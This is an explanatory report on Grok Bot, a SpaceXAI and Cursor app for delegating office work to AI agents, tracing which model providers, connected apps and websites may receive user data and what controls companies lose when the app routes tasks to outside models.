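# Grok Bot and outside AI providers: where user data goes and what companies can control

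## What Grok Bot is and what Musk announced

Grok Bot is an app for handing office work to AI agents, which are programs that carry out jobs of many steps on their own. SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it in beta on 11 August 2026. The app uses the servers, accounts and contracts of Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools that SpaceX bought the same week. SpaceXAI built the app around its own Grok models, but on 7 October Musk announced that SpaceX would use whichever model suits a task, including models from Anthropic, Midjourney and Suno. A company that had vetted one supplier now has to find out which others may receive its data, on what terms, and whether it can exclude them.

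### How the product works

The user messages a Bot from a phone or desktop, as they would text a colleague. The Bot works on a cloud computer with a web browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typed commands). That computer is always on, so the Bot keeps working after the user closes their laptop. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), the Bots finish jobs from end to end and come back to the user only when something needs approval.

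Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* describes two ways a Bot reaches other services. If a service offers a connector, often built on MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software), the Bot uses it. Otherwise, the Bot signs in with the user's login and operates the service's ordinary screens by clicking and typing. This matters to anyone drawing up a list of permitted apps, because a Bot can also reach services that have no connector.

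SpaceXAI's phrase "a computer of its own" is a little misleading, because all of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, though each has a separate screen. In its launch note, Cursor told users to treat any login or file on that computer as available to all of their Bots. Someone who sets up one Bot for expenses and another for recruiting therefore gives both access to the same logins and files.

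The Bots also keep context from earlier conversations and can message one another in threads and group chats. A user can demonstrate a task once, and the software saves the steps as a routine that it repeats on demand or on a schedule. SpaceXAI says that in its own offices, a sales Bot puts notes from call transcripts into the customer database, an operations Bot seats new hires and processes invoices from Gmail, and an engineering Bot reproduces a fault, files a ticket and passes the repair to another Bot. Much of that material concerns customers, suppliers and recruits who never chose to use Grok Bot. The launch post is marketing, but it shows how the company intends the Bots to be used. One employee praises a routine for running "without me verifying and reviewing".

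### Who can use it

At launch, only SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium subscribers had access, and enterprise customers could join a waitlist. SpaceXAI opened the app to more plans around 21 August. By 2 September, the product's main documentation page, Cursor's *Grok Bot*, listed every paid individual Cursor plan, the Cursor Teams plan and linked SuperGrok subscriptions. By 4 September, Cursor had added Linux to the supported systems and self-serve Grok Business seats to the plans. Enterprise access also came in September. Because these details changed so quickly, a statement about what the product allows is of little use without a date.

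This report distinguishes three kinds of customer. An individual subscribes and makes decisions alone, even if the work belongs to an employer. A self-serve Teams customer is an organisation that signs up online and gets shared billing and some administration. An Enterprise customer buys Cursor's plan for larger organisations, and most administrator controls are available only on that plan. Two colleagues can therefore use the same app with quite different protections, and an employer's settings may not apply at all to an employee with a personal subscription.

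Grok Bot had only 418,000 weekly users in the week ending 14 September, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree (송, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, had reportedly passed three million.

### The companies and their names

Musk founded xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI and later folded it into SpaceX, where it became SpaceXAI. In the week of the October announcement, he said it would be renamed SpaceXSI. Documents from different months may therefore use any of these three names for the same business.

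Cursor is the name of a product and the service around it, while the legal entity is a company called Anysphere. When Grok Bot appeared on 11 August, The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* described SpaceXAI and Cursor as merging into one company. The purchase has since closed, completing a process that began with a partnership in April, and Cursor announced that it "has officially been acquired by SpaceX". The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* and Verdict (2026) both date the closing to 14 August, and the former reports that SpaceX confirmed it in a regulatory filing. Cursor kept its name and Anysphere remained the legal entity, so the party to the customer's contract has a different name from the brand on the app.

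The takeover also made Cursor's access to outside models less certain. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then, Cursor would keep the existing OpenAI models but get no new ones. OpenAI said it was ending the contract because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and it pointed to past breaches by Musk's companies. The contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control.

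Anthropic's position is different because it is both a competitor of SpaceXAI and a large customer of SpaceX. In May it agreed to pay close to $45bn for computing, according to an Axios report that The Next Web cites. It has also been a supplier since October. Neither relationship guarantees that Claude will stay available in Grok Bot, and OpenAI's notice shows that the list of companies behind the app can shrink.

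### The announcement of 7 October

Musk announced in a post on X that SpaceX "will use the best back end model for any given task". *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the choice will be whatever is "most likely to give you the best outcome". He named Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic had released in September; Midjourney, which makes images; and Suno, which makes music. He also mentioned "other leading APIs". An API is the connection through which one company's software calls another company's model.

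In a follow-up, Musk added that simple questions go to small, fast models and questions with complex answers go to large ones. He did not name any company for either group. *Grok Bot usará Claude Opus 5.5 y otros modelos rivales* (Miranda, 2026), the source for this rule, prints the follow-up in Spanish as part of a single announcement.

Musk described model routing, in which software chooses which AI model handles each request. A company whose model answers a request is a model provider. Data protection contracts use the term subprocessor for an outside company that handles customer data on behalf of the service the customer has hired. Suppose a firm hires Cursor, an employee asks a Bot to summarise a client's letter, and Cursor's software sends the letter to Claude on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic is then the model provider and usually also a subprocessor for that letter, although the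 firm never signed anything with Anthropic.

The post left out nearly everything someone would need to know to approve the product, including which provider handles which task. What the three companies make is only a partial guide. A request for a picture might go to Midjourney or stay in-house, because SpaceXAI has its own image generator, Imagine. The provider for music is easier to guess, because SpaceXAI has no music model. The post also mentions "other leading APIs" without naming them.

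Musk also did not say what data would be sent with a request. A Bot that drafts a reply to an email could send the model a one-line instruction, the email, the whole thread or an image of the screen, and these would expose very different amounts of information. He did not mention any way for users to refuse. Some of the replies asked how the app would treat personal information once a conversation passed to a company such as Anthropic, and some users wanted an opt-out. Musk offered no real explanation, 송 reports.

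Musk gave no prices, and Cursor's existing rules only partly explain what users will be charged. Cursor charges the providers' list prices for third-party models, according to *Available models*, a help page about its coding product, but Grok Bot conversations draw on a separate allowance. In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a Cursor staff member told HarryMunro that coding agents started by a Bot run in the user's own Cursor account and count against the ordinary Cursor plan. Musk did not say whether a task sent to Claude or Suno uses up the Grok Bot allowance faster.

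### "Will use" and "now uses"

Musk wrote in the future tense and gave no start date beyond "going forward", but many reports presented the change as already in force. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), published on 10 October, compared 13 headlines with the text of the post and rated seven as supported, five as stretched and one as unsupported. It also found that Android Headlines had assigned Claude "heavy reasoning and coding", a division of labour that appears in none of the documents it collected. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site that uses an AI model as the judge, so its ratings deserve less weight than the wording it reproduces. The mistake about timing is understandable, because "going forward" can mean "from this moment" and headlines leave little room to clarify.

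The reporters who wrote "now" may also have been right. On the same day, Lauren, a member of the Grok Bot team who posts as @poteto, wrote that all Bots run on Opus 5.5. 송 relays that statement and a report, traced to the news site 9to5Mac, that Grok Bot could use the model from 7 October. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Cursor's own help article uses the present tense to describe routing to Claude as the way Grok Bot works. However, the newest entry in the product's changelog on 10 October did not mention Claude, Opus or Anthropic.

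A staff member's statement and a company help article are stronger evidence than a gap in a changelog, so it is reasonable to treat Claude as in service by 10 October at the latest. Neither source establishes when it began, because the help article is undated and Lauren did not say how long the arrangement had been in place. A company reviewing its past use of Grok Bot therefore cannot assume that outside processing started on 7 October.

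Another reason for caution about that date is that work could reach an outside provider through Cursor, whatever model ran the Bot itself. If a Bot starts a Cursor coding agent without naming a model, the agent uses the default in the user's Cursor settings, and Cursor has long sold access to Claude and other outside models.

Lauren's account is also hard to reconcile with Musk's. If every Bot runs on Opus 5.5, Anthropic receives some data from every task, but if simple questions go to small, fast models, it receives data from only some tasks. The accounts could both be true if Claude directs each Bot and hands simpler tasks to other models, but neither Lauren nor Musk described such an arrangement. Until SpaceXAI or Cursor publishes an explanation of how tasks are routed, the cautious assumption is that any task given to a Bot may reach Anthropic.

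### Timeline, August to November 2026

- 11 August: SpaceXAI and Cursor launch Grok Bot in beta for three subscription plans, with a waitlist for Enterprise.
- 14 August: SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor.
- About 21 August: SpaceXAI opens the app to more plans.
- 28 August: OpenAI gives notice that it will stop supplying models to Cursor.
- September: Enterprise customers gain access. Late in the month, teams become able to publish a shared Bot that colleagues use in the app or in Slack.
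- 7 October: Musk announces the use of outside models. A member of the Grok Bot team writes that all Bots run on Claude Opus 5.5.
- 12 November: the shutoff date that OpenAI proposed for its models in Cursor.

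## Tracing what data leaves and who receives it

Every task a user gives a Bot goes to Cursor's servers first. Parts of it can then go to an AI model, connected apps such as Gmail, and ordinary websites, and a different contract may cover each. SpaceXAI documents most of this path on a website that still uses the company's old name, xAI.

### From the app to the model and back

The fullest account is xAI's *Grok Bot security*, in its version of 23 November. A request travels roughly as follows:

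1. The user types a request in the desktop or phone app, and the app sends it to Cursor's servers.
2. Cursor's software applies any team policies, chooses a model and sends it a request. The model may belong to SpaceXAI or to an outside provider.
3. The model returns either an answer or an instruction for the next action, such as opening a web page or searching a mailbox.
4. The software carries out the action. Browsing, typed commands and file handling happen on the hosted computer, the user's machine in Cursor's cloud. Calls to most connected apps go out from Cursor's servers.
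5. The result goes into a new model request, and the cycle repeats until the Bot finishes or needs the user.

xAI does not spell out the cycle in the last three steps, but agents generally work this way, and it fits xAI's statement that the model sees the results of app calls. One typed sentence can therefore lead to dozens of model requests. According to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, as of 12 November, the choice of model can differ from one request to the next. A single task may thus put data in front of several providers.

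Besides using the app, users can message their Bots through X Chat or by tagging @bot on X, and colleagues can talk to a team's Bot in Slack. X or Slack then handles the message in addition to Cursor. Files on a user's laptop can also leave it if the user lets a Bot run commands there. On 23 November, the default was to ask the user for permission every time.

The hosted computers are in the United States, but xAI promises to keep model processing in the country only for customers who enrol in Cursor's US data residency programme.

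The basic design seems not to have changed, though the controls around it have. On 31 October, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* described the same arrangement of thin apps, cloud computers and connectors.

### What a model request can contain

The typed prompt is often the smallest part of a model request. xAI says Grok Bot also gathers and includes material such as web pages, app results and command output. Attachments add more data. As of 31 October, Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot* listed a desktop limit of 20 attachments per message, with documents of up to 250 MB each, and accepted file types including email files, spreadsheets, audio and video. Cursor does not explain whether the model receives whole files or only extracts.

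A Bot's memory can add older material to a request. Each Bot keeps preferences, facts and summaries of its earlier work, and all of a user's Bots can access a few details such as the user's name and time zone. Neither company has published how much of this goes into each request. A Bot that summarised a redundancy plan in September could include part of that summary in a November task, and so send it to a provider that had no part in the original work.

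When a Bot operates a website by clicking, the model probably receives screenshots. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* (12 November) describes an activity log that counts screenshots without keeping them, but does not explain where the images go. A screenshot captures whatever is in the window, including names unrelated to the task.

A second AI model, Auto Review, may see much of the same material. It checks risky actions before they happen and takes the user's own messages into account. It also appears to read outgoing mail, because xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* (23 November) says an email from the Bot's own address must wait for the user if Auto Review cannot fully read an attachment. xAI does not say which company's model this is.

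Cursor keeps some secrets from the model. When a user connects an app, the app issues a token, a string of characters that gives access to the account. Cursor stores these tokens on its own servers and makes the calls to the app, so neither the model nor the hosted computer receives them. The model also never receives passwords that the user saves in Vault, Grok Bot's password store, or types into a Secure Form, a box that appears when a Bot needs to sign in. The software enters them directly into the web page. Connected password managers such as 1Password work similarly, and a masked card keeps API keys from the model. The Bot can still see which logins the user has saved and any saved contact details.

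Saved payment cards are the documented exception. When a user chats with a Bot in the app, the Bot can read a Vault card's number and security code to type them at a checkout, and it does not need separate approval for each payment. Both of xAI's pages dated 23 November say this. However, xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ*, dated 12 November, says the software fills in saved cards without the model seeing them. Reviewers should rely on the 23 November account because it is newer and more specific. A user who wants to keep a card number from the model can enter it in a Secure Form for each purchase and leave the save option unticked.

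These protections work only in the places built for them. xAI mentions no filter that would remove a password from a spreadsheet or an old email before the text reaches a model. If the user has connected Gmail or Outlook, a Bot can also read one-time login codes that websites email to the user, although xAI tells users never to paste such codes into a chat. Keeping a password secret also doesn't hide what is in the account. Once the Bot has signed in to a payroll site, the salaries on the page are treated like any other content for the next model request.

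### Three routes to an outside company

An outside company can receive a customer's data as a **model provider** even if the customer has no account with it and never learns its name. As of 12 November, xAI stated that only providers on Cursor's sub-processor list can process customer data.

A company can also receive data as a **connected app**. The user authorises Grok Bot to use their existing account with that company, and the Bot can then do whatever both the connector and the account allow. xAI's *Use the computer and apps* (12 November) says that the Gmail connector can search, read, draft and send mail, and that Slack messages appear under the user's name. Grok Bot signs in to Google as Grok, not Cursor, so administrators can look for an app with that name in Google's console.

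One connector can involve more than one company. xAI's table of connector addresses lists an address at merge.dev, as well as the service's own, for QuickBooks, Workday, WhatsApp Business and every Zoho product in the table. Merge sells software that links business apps. A firm that connects its Zoho customer database therefore has to ask about Merge too, even though it didn't choose Merge.

Bots can also add connectors that are not in the catalogue, using a web address or a command that runs on the hosted computer, so the list of recipients can grow during a task. xAI mentions a specific approval step only for servers on private networks or with private security certificates, but a team's connector policy can block others.

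The third route is a **website** that the Bot visits in the hosted computer's browser, often under the user's login. Data leaves whenever the Bot fills in a form, uploads a file or posts a message. Searches can also disclose data, such as a customer's name. xAI's security page covers a web search tool but does not identify the company that answers the queries.

A Bot may be able to reach the same service by two of these routes. Constantin relays a Business Insider interview with an early user who kept Grok Bot but did not connect it to his email. That is a sensible precaution, but his Bots can still read his email if he signs in to it through the hosted computer's browser. Similarly, a company that blocks a connector leaves the service's website open unless it also sets a network policy.

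The route matters because it decides which contract applies. Suppose a customer list ends up at Google:

- If Cursor sent it to a Google model, Google holds it under its agreement with Cursor. The firm must look to its own Cursor contract for any promises about what Google may do with the data.
- If the Bot saved it to the firm's Google Drive through a connector, the firm's own agreement with Google applies, and the file stays there until someone deletes it.
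- If the Bot uploaded it through the browser to an employee's personal Google account, the terms are the ones that the employee accepted. The employer may have no contract with Google that covers the file.

Cursor's zero data retention arrangements apply only to the first case. A reviewer who assumes they cover the whole product will miss the places where a Bot is most likely to leave a permanent copy.

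### The route to Midjourney and Suno

Musk listed Midjourney and Suno with Claude as "back end" models, which suggests the model-provider route, with Cursor's or SpaceXAI's software calling them directly. xAI's documentation does not confirm this. Its FAQ of 12 November mentions Opus 5.5 as a model that may handle a task, but does not mention Midjourney or Suno. The table of connector addresses, as of 23 November, also omits both companies.

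That table does not rule out a connector, because xAI notes that Cursor's Team Marketplace contains others. A Bot could also open either company's website and use the user's own subscription. All three routes are possible, and xAI has not documented which one Grok Bot uses, or whether it uses either service at all.

The sub-processor list offers a partial check. If xAI's rule about the list holds, a company missing from it cannot receive customer data as a model provider. So if Midjourney is missing, a picture from Midjourney must have come through a connector or the website. If Midjourney is listed, it is permitted to receive data as a model provider, but the list does not show whether a particular picture came that way.

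It is just as unclear what data a Bot sends when it requests an image. It might send only a one-line description, or it might include part of the conversation for context, which could contain customer details. Until SpaceXAI publishes this information, the safest assumption is that anything in the conversation could reach the image or music provider.

### Why separate Bots do not keep data apart

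Cursor runs each user's hosted computer as a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and memory, to keep users' work separate. But one user's Bots are not isolated from each other and share files, browser sessions and command-line logins.

Anyone tracing data therefore has to work user by user. If a recruiting Bot saves a folder of CVs, an expenses Bot can open it later, and the expenses Bot's request may go to a different model provider. Deleting the recruiting Bot may leave its files and logins on the computer. xAI advises using a separate Cursor user for work that needs real separation.

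A Bot shared by a team, which Cursor's pages of 31 October call a shared Bot and xAI's newer pages call a Team Bot, behaves differently. In a private chat, it usually works on the computer of whoever is talking to it and asks before using that person's connected accounts. In Slack channels and group chats, it has its own computer. Any secrets, apps or files that its owner adds are available in every teammate's chat, so if the owner uploads a price list for one colleague, everyone with access to the Bot can get it.

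### Coding agents that a Bot launches

When a Bot hands programming work to Cursor's coding agents, the agents run on separate computers but in the user's own Cursor account, so the user can watch and manage them on Cursor's website.

The Cursor staff member told HarryMunro that if a user tells Grok Bot which model to use for a coding task, it passes the choice along. Cursor's Free and Plus plans offer only its own models, including Grok. Most other plans offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though OpenAI's may no longer be available since the proposed shutoff on 12 November.

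Naming a model sets the model only for the coding agent. Grok Bot picks the model that reads the user's message and writes the agent's instructions. If a developer pastes a customer's error log into a Bot chat and asks for a Grok coding agent to fix the fault, the log may already have gone to Anthropic by the time the Grok agent starts. A developer who needs to keep the log with one provider should start the coding agent directly in Cursor.

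### An invented example with 200 customer records

Lena, a hypothetical furniture seller, keeps her customer records in Zoho CRM. She asks a Bot to find the 200 people who bought a table last year, draft an email offering them matching chairs, and order a picture and a short piece of music for the email.

Cursor's software sends her message to a model, the model returns a request for the records, and the Zoho connector fetches them. Each record has eight fields: name, email address, phone number, postal address, last order, order date, amount spent and notes from sales calls. The next model request can include up to 1,600 pieces of information, though the email needs perhaps two fields, the name and the last order. The sales notes are the most worrying because they may mention a divorce or an illness that explains why someone was buying furniture.

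The Bot saves the finished text as a draft in Gmail. It writes a description of oak chairs in morning light for the picture and asks for calm piano music. Neither request needs customer data. The table shows where everything could go, based on the pages of 12 and 23 November.

| Recipient | What it gets | Do the documents settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Lena's message, the records and the draft | Yes. Requests pass through its servers. |
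| Lena's hosted computer, run by Cursor | Any file of records that the Bot saves | Partly. All her Bots could open the file, but the Bot may not save one. |
| Provider of the Bot's model | Her message, some or all of the records, and the draft | Partly. It is SpaceXAI or a company on the sub-processor list, but Lena cannot see which. |
| Provider of the Auto Review model | The proposed action and relevant messages, possibly including the draft | Partly. xAI describes the check but does not name the provider. |
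| Zoho | The search for table buyers. It already holds the records. | Yes. |
| Merge | Probably the search and the records that come back | Partly. xAI lists its address but not what passes through it. |
| Google | The draft email | Yes. |
| Image provider, perhaps Midjourney | At least the description of the picture | No. The provider, the route and any extra data are all unknown. |
| Music provider, perhaps Suno | At least the description of the music | No, for the same reasons. |

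Lena could avoid most of this by changing the request. If she asks the Bot for an email template with a blank for the name and sends the emails from Zoho herself, the 200 records never need to enter a model request. She could also ask another Bot that has never handled the customer list for the picture and music. The two Bots would still share a computer, but the second Bot's conversation would contain no customer details to pass on.

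## Choosing, restricting and identifying the model

Lena could not tell which company's model read her customer records in Grok Bot. In Cursor, by contrast, programmers pick a model from a menu, Enterprise administrators can limit the menu to approved models, and a usage page lists the models that did the work. Grok Bot uses the same accounts, but by late November 2026, xAI's documentation stated that those settings did not carry over, except to the coding agents that a Bot launches.

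### Choosing a model

Grok Bot has no model picker for customers. Cursor said so in the product's first documentation, at the start of September, and xAI still said so on 23 November. Both also warned that the mix of models can change and that they do not guarantee a fixed set of vendors, so anyone who approves Grok Bot is approving a group of suppliers that may change.

In August, the site RuntimeWire reported finding a hidden model picker that listed 33 models. Customers cannot open it, so it gives them no choice of model, and the list does not prove that any model on it ever received customer data. However, its length suggests that the software could work with far more models than Musk named in October.

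Disabling a model in Cursor's settings only removes it from the menu in the code editor, so it doesn't stop Grok Bot from using that model. In the Cursor forum thread *Custom model usage keeps rising when exclusively using Grok or Composer*, snowmead described disabling everything except two of the company's own models, yet usage of other companies' models kept rising all month. A staff member replied that most of it came from Grok Bot, from Cursor's automatic code reviewer and from some agent sessions set to use an OpenAI model.

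A user might tell the Bot to use only Grok. Cursor's staff told HarryMunro that this works for coding agents, but neither company documents that it affects the Bot's own work. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because Cursor's software has to pick a model before any model can read the instruction. Team Rules, the standing instructions that an administrator can impose on every Bot, have the same problem. A rule like "never use Claude" would probably reach Claude with the rest of the request.

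In the October copy of its administrators' page, xAI wrote that Cursor manages model selection, but by 12 November it had changed this to "Grok Bot manages model selection". The edit may mean nothing, and a diagram in the security page of 23 November still shows Cursor selecting the model. Customers who want to know how the model is chosen should ask Cursor, since Grok Bot is an app, not a company.

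### Restricting the models

A company may care more about keeping one provider out than about which model does the work. Cursor's Enterprise plan has a setting for this, the team model allowlist, which specifies the models staff may use. Suppose an engineering firm has promised a client that no project data will go to Anthropic, so its administrator leaves Claude off the list. The firm's programmers can no longer select Claude in the editor, but a project manager then pastes the client's specification into a Bot chat. Versions of the documentation differ on whether the list protects the specification in this case.

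In the earliest version, Cursor said a company could "partially" restrict Grok Bot's models. The allowlist applied by default, but Cursor did not guarantee enforcement and told customers to treat it as "configuration dependent". That page is undated, but it must come from between 1 and 3 September. *Cursor Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the documentation, records that Cursor published its first Grok Bot documentation on 1 September and moved the security material to new pages on 3 September. The undated page still contains that material.

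The new security page said substantially the same thing. A copy held by xAI must date from 23 September or later, because it describes an export feature that Cursor first documented that day. In the matching FAQ, xAI had dropped the word "Partially" and began by saying there was no guarantee. This version was in place when Musk made his announcement on 7 October, and it fits news reports calling the restriction advisory.

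By 2 November the answer had become "No", in a copy of the FAQ from xAI. The pages dated 12 and 23 November agree.

| | September wording | November wording |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company restrict the models? | "Partially" at first, then no guarantee of enforcement | "No" |
| What does the allowlist do? | Grok Bot follows it by default, without a guarantee | It "does not govern Grok Bot" |
| What do administrators acknowledge? | Grok Bot may not follow the list | Grok Bot may use outside models whatever the list contains |
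| What do usage records show? | The model that served each request | Grok Bot usage, without the model (23 November) |
| What determines the bill? | The model that served the request | Not covered on the security page (23 November) |

Under the September wording, the engineering firm could ask Cursor in writing whether the firm's own configuration followed the list, then check the answer against the usage records. The protection was weak because neither company ever explained what "configuration dependent" meant. The November wording leaves the firm nothing to check, so it has to assume that a specification pasted into a Bot chat may reach Anthropic.

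It is unclear whether the software changed or only its description did. Grok Bot may have ignored allowlists from the start, in which case the November pages corrected an earlier overstatement. A company that relied on its allowlist in September therefore cannot be sure that it worked then.

Administrators who enabled Grok Bot in September may have accepted the weaker statement and never seen the stronger one. xAI said on 12 November that teams with an allowlist see the acknowledgement when they enable Grok Bot, but did not mention showing it again. Self-serve Teams customers have no allowlist. For most of them, Grok Bot is on by default and has no off switch, so nobody has to click through a notice about models.

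### Why other settings do not replace the allowlist

xAI's list of administrator controls on 12 November is long. It covers email addresses for Bots, meetings, connected apps, network destinations, scripts, logging and deletion, among other things. None of the settings restricts models.

An Enterprise administrator can use the network policy to block destinations, but the policy mainly controls traffic from the hosted computer, and requests to model providers go out from Cursor's servers. Blocking Anthropic's domain should therefore stop a Bot from opening Anthropic's website, but not stop Cursor from sending a request to Claude. An administrator who tests the block by asking a Bot to visit the site would see the visit fail and could wrongly conclude that requests to Claude are blocked too.

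Inference hooks let a company's own server allow or deny each model request, so the company can block particular content from reaching any model. xAI does not describe them as a way to send a request to a different model.

Enrolling in Cursor's US data residency programme may also narrow the choice of models. xAI refers customers to a list of "supported models" for the programme, which implies that some models are not supported. A company that wants to exclude a provider could ask whether enrolling would do so. But the programme's rule is about geography, so Cursor could later find a way to meet it without excluding that provider.

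Cursor's coding product offers finer control. When Claude Fable 5.1 became available there on 1 September, customers on the Enterprise plan or using Privacy Mode needed an administrator's approval to use it, according to Tech Dev Notes. xAI does not say whether the same approval requirement applies to Grok Bot. Its statement that Grok Bot may use outside models "regardless of your model access control settings" suggests that administrators should not rely on that requirement.

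A company that must exclude a provider has to either keep the relevant data out of Grok Bot or get a written commitment from Cursor. xAI tells customers whose contracts restrict subprocessors to contact their account team. Customers may also have a legal right to object to a particular subprocessor.

### The older promise about blocklists

Cursor has also made a much stronger promise about its service as a whole, writing on its security page that it "respects model blocklists and will not send requests to models on a blocklist". A customer could exclude Claude either by putting it on a blocklist of forbidden models or by leaving it off an allowlist of permitted ones.

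The promise predates Grok Bot. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, captured the sentence on 12 May 2026 in its record *Subprocessor Management and Vendor Risk Program*. Cursor's Chinese version of the page also includes it, in a note below the list of suppliers that handle customer data. That placement suggests Cursor meant it as reassurance about where data goes.

The last capture that confirms the promise is from 11 September, a month after Grok Bot's launch and about ten days after Cursor first published documentation for it. The page was then dated 25 August. ConductAtlas reports in *Model blocklist requests prohibited* (2026) that it checked the sentence on 5 October, but it used its saved copy, not the live page. It is unclear whether the promise survived the October announcement, but readers can check Cursor's current security page.

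If "blocklist" means a list that a customer sets, this promise seems to contradict the November pages. ConductAtlas points out that the sentence does not specify who controls the list. Cursor may have meant a list that it keeps itself, or it may have been writing only about the code editor. The November pages are the better basis for planning because they are newer and deal specifically with Grok Bot. A customer who chose Cursor partly because of the general promise still has reason to ask, in writing, whether it covers Grok Bot.

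### Finding out afterwards which model answered

In September, the lack of a model picker mattered less than it does now, because customers could look up the model later. Cursor wrote that usage analytics showed the model that "actually served" each request. The record included failovers, where the software switches to a second model because the first is unavailable. Billing was also based on the model that served the request, so customers could check the invoice too.

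At least some individual users have been able to identify the models from these records. In *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, a thread on Cursor's forum, the user zayadur noticed many requests to "claude-opus-5-thinking-low" and "cursor-grok-4.6-high-fast" while a Bot was working, though zayadur had selected neither model and had started no coding agents. Another user counted 52 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) of Claude Opus use. A Cursor staff member confirmed that Grok Bot picks these models on the company's servers.

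A screenshot dated 1 September, posted in a reply in the thread, is the best evidence of when Anthropic began to receive data from Grok Bot. Claude was doing some of the work at least five weeks before Musk announced it. A company that used Grok Bot in early September should count Anthropic as a possible recipient of its data from that period.

The labels also give some idea of how the routing worked. Zayadur saw usage "bouncing between" Claude and Grok, so a single Bot's work could involve both at that time. This supports the idea that one model handles part of a task and passes other parts on, although zayadur's own theory, that Claude ran the Bot's helper agents, was a guess. The ending "thinking-low" probably means the software had set Claude to reason only briefly. This setting can make two answers from the same model differ in quality, and a record of only the model's name would not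 include it.

By 23 November, xAI had reversed its description. It now says that usage and spending views record the activity as Grok Bot usage, not by model, and the sentence about billing is gone from the security page. Again, it is unclear whether Cursor removed a feature or corrected the documentation. A customer can check by comparing September and November entries on the usage page. If the older entries still name models, exporting them would be sensible in case they disappear.

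Other logs do not obviously fill the gap:

- **Audit logs** cover sign-ins, settings and events such as the creation of a Bot.
- **Action Recording** captures what a Bot did, including work it handed to other agents. xAI's description of the events does not mention the model. The setting is off by default, and Cursor keeps the records for 90 days.
- **Conversation Insights** groups a team's chats by type of work and level of automation.
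- **OpenTelemetry Export** sends usage data and recorded actions to a company's own system. xAI refers to a technical reference that lists every field, and this is the first place to look for one that names the model.

All four require the Enterprise plan. A self-serve Teams administrator sees usage broken down by product, and that breakdown does not identify a provider.

### What the missing record costs an auditor

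Suppose a model provider announces on 20 November that intruders read the requests it received from 3 to 5 November. An auditor at a customer firm must find out whether those requests included the firm's data. With the September records, the auditor could filter the usage page for that provider's models on those dates. If no requests came up, the inquiry might end there. If any did, the auditor could ask the staff who made them what they had been working on.

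Because the auditor has only a total for Grok Bot, it has to treat every task from those three days as possibly exposed. The firm may warn clients whose data never reached the provider, or warn nobody because it cannot show that any particular client was affected. It can ask Cursor to search Cursor's own records, but it then depends on how quickly Cursor responds, how well it cooperates, and how long it keeps those records.

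Losing the allowlist makes this worse. A firm that can reliably exclude a provider can respond to an incident there by saying it sent the provider no requests, without checking any logs. Without that control, it could still measure the damage if it could see which requests went to the provider. In November, xAI's documentation offered no way to reliably exclude a provider or to see which requests it had received.

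Individual users also lose useful information when model names are hidden. Zayadur spotted the Claude entries while trying to explain why about $100 of prepaid Cursor credit had disappeared before the Bot's weekly allowance ran out. Cursor's staff first blamed usage beyond the weekly limit, then withdrew that explanation. The model names showed that the activity did not result from the user's own choices, although they did not settle the dispute. A single line for Grok Bot would have made the complaint harder to investigate.

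### The case for automatic routing

It makes sense not to ask users to choose a model, because most people who give a Bot their invoices don't know which model reads invoices best, and the answer changes quickly. Tech Dev Notes lists new documentation pages for seven models in Cursor between 12 August and 22 September, from SpaceXAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. On 22 September, Claude Opus 5.5 replaced Opus 5 at a price per token about 20% lower. A user who had chosen Opus 5 would have had to notice the change and switch.

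Routing can also keep a long job running by switching the Bot to another model if the provider has an outage overnight, while the user is asleep. It also helps when a provider withdraws completely, as OpenAI planned to do in November, because users who had never chosen an OpenAI model would have nothing to change.

The steps in a task may also differ greatly in difficulty. Reading the date on a receipt does not need the same model as deciding whether an expense claim breaks company policy. Software that sends the first step to a small model and the second to a large one can be faster and cheaper without doing worse work. It also spares users from choosing a model dozens of times per task.

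These are reasons to make automatic choice the default, but they don't justify preventing administrators from excluding a provider, because software can choose the best model from an approved list. A shorter list would leave the software fewer models to fall back on, but a company could reasonably accept that trade-off. These reasons also don't justify withholding the record of which model was used. The router must have that information, and keeping it from the customer does not improve quality or reliability.

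### Who gains from the choice

Musk promised that the software would choose whatever was most likely to give the user the best outcome. SpaceX makes that choice and also pays for the model's use. Cursor's *Plans and billing* describes a weekly amount of usage included in the subscription. Within that amount, the user pays the same whichever model the software chooses, but SpaceX spends less if it chooses a small model over a large one, and avoids paying an outside provider if it chooses Grok.

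The sums can be large compared with a subscription. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, Cursor's staff told a user that $69.94 of Grok Bot usage on the dashboard had used none of the user's $20 allowance for outside models. That figure may not be what the usage cost SpaceX, but it shows how quickly an agent that takes dozens of steps can run up charges.

In November, Musk admitted that the costs of usage were unsustainable, and the company cut usage allowances. This shows that the company was under pressure to save money, though it does not prove that the software began to favour cheaper models. Switching to a cheaper model is much less visible than reducing an allowance, because users notice when a Bot stops working but may not notice that its summaries have become slightly worse, especially if no record shows that the model changed.

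The incentive changes once a customer has used up the weekly amount, because extra usage costs the customer money. If the price still depends on the model, choosing an expensive one raises the bill. Cursor's coding product has worked this way since 24 August, when its automatic modes began charging the list price of whichever model they picked. For Grok Bot, the November security page no longer explains the link between model and price. A monthly limit helps contain the cost, although Cursor warns that a Bot can finish a job even if doing so exceeds the limit.

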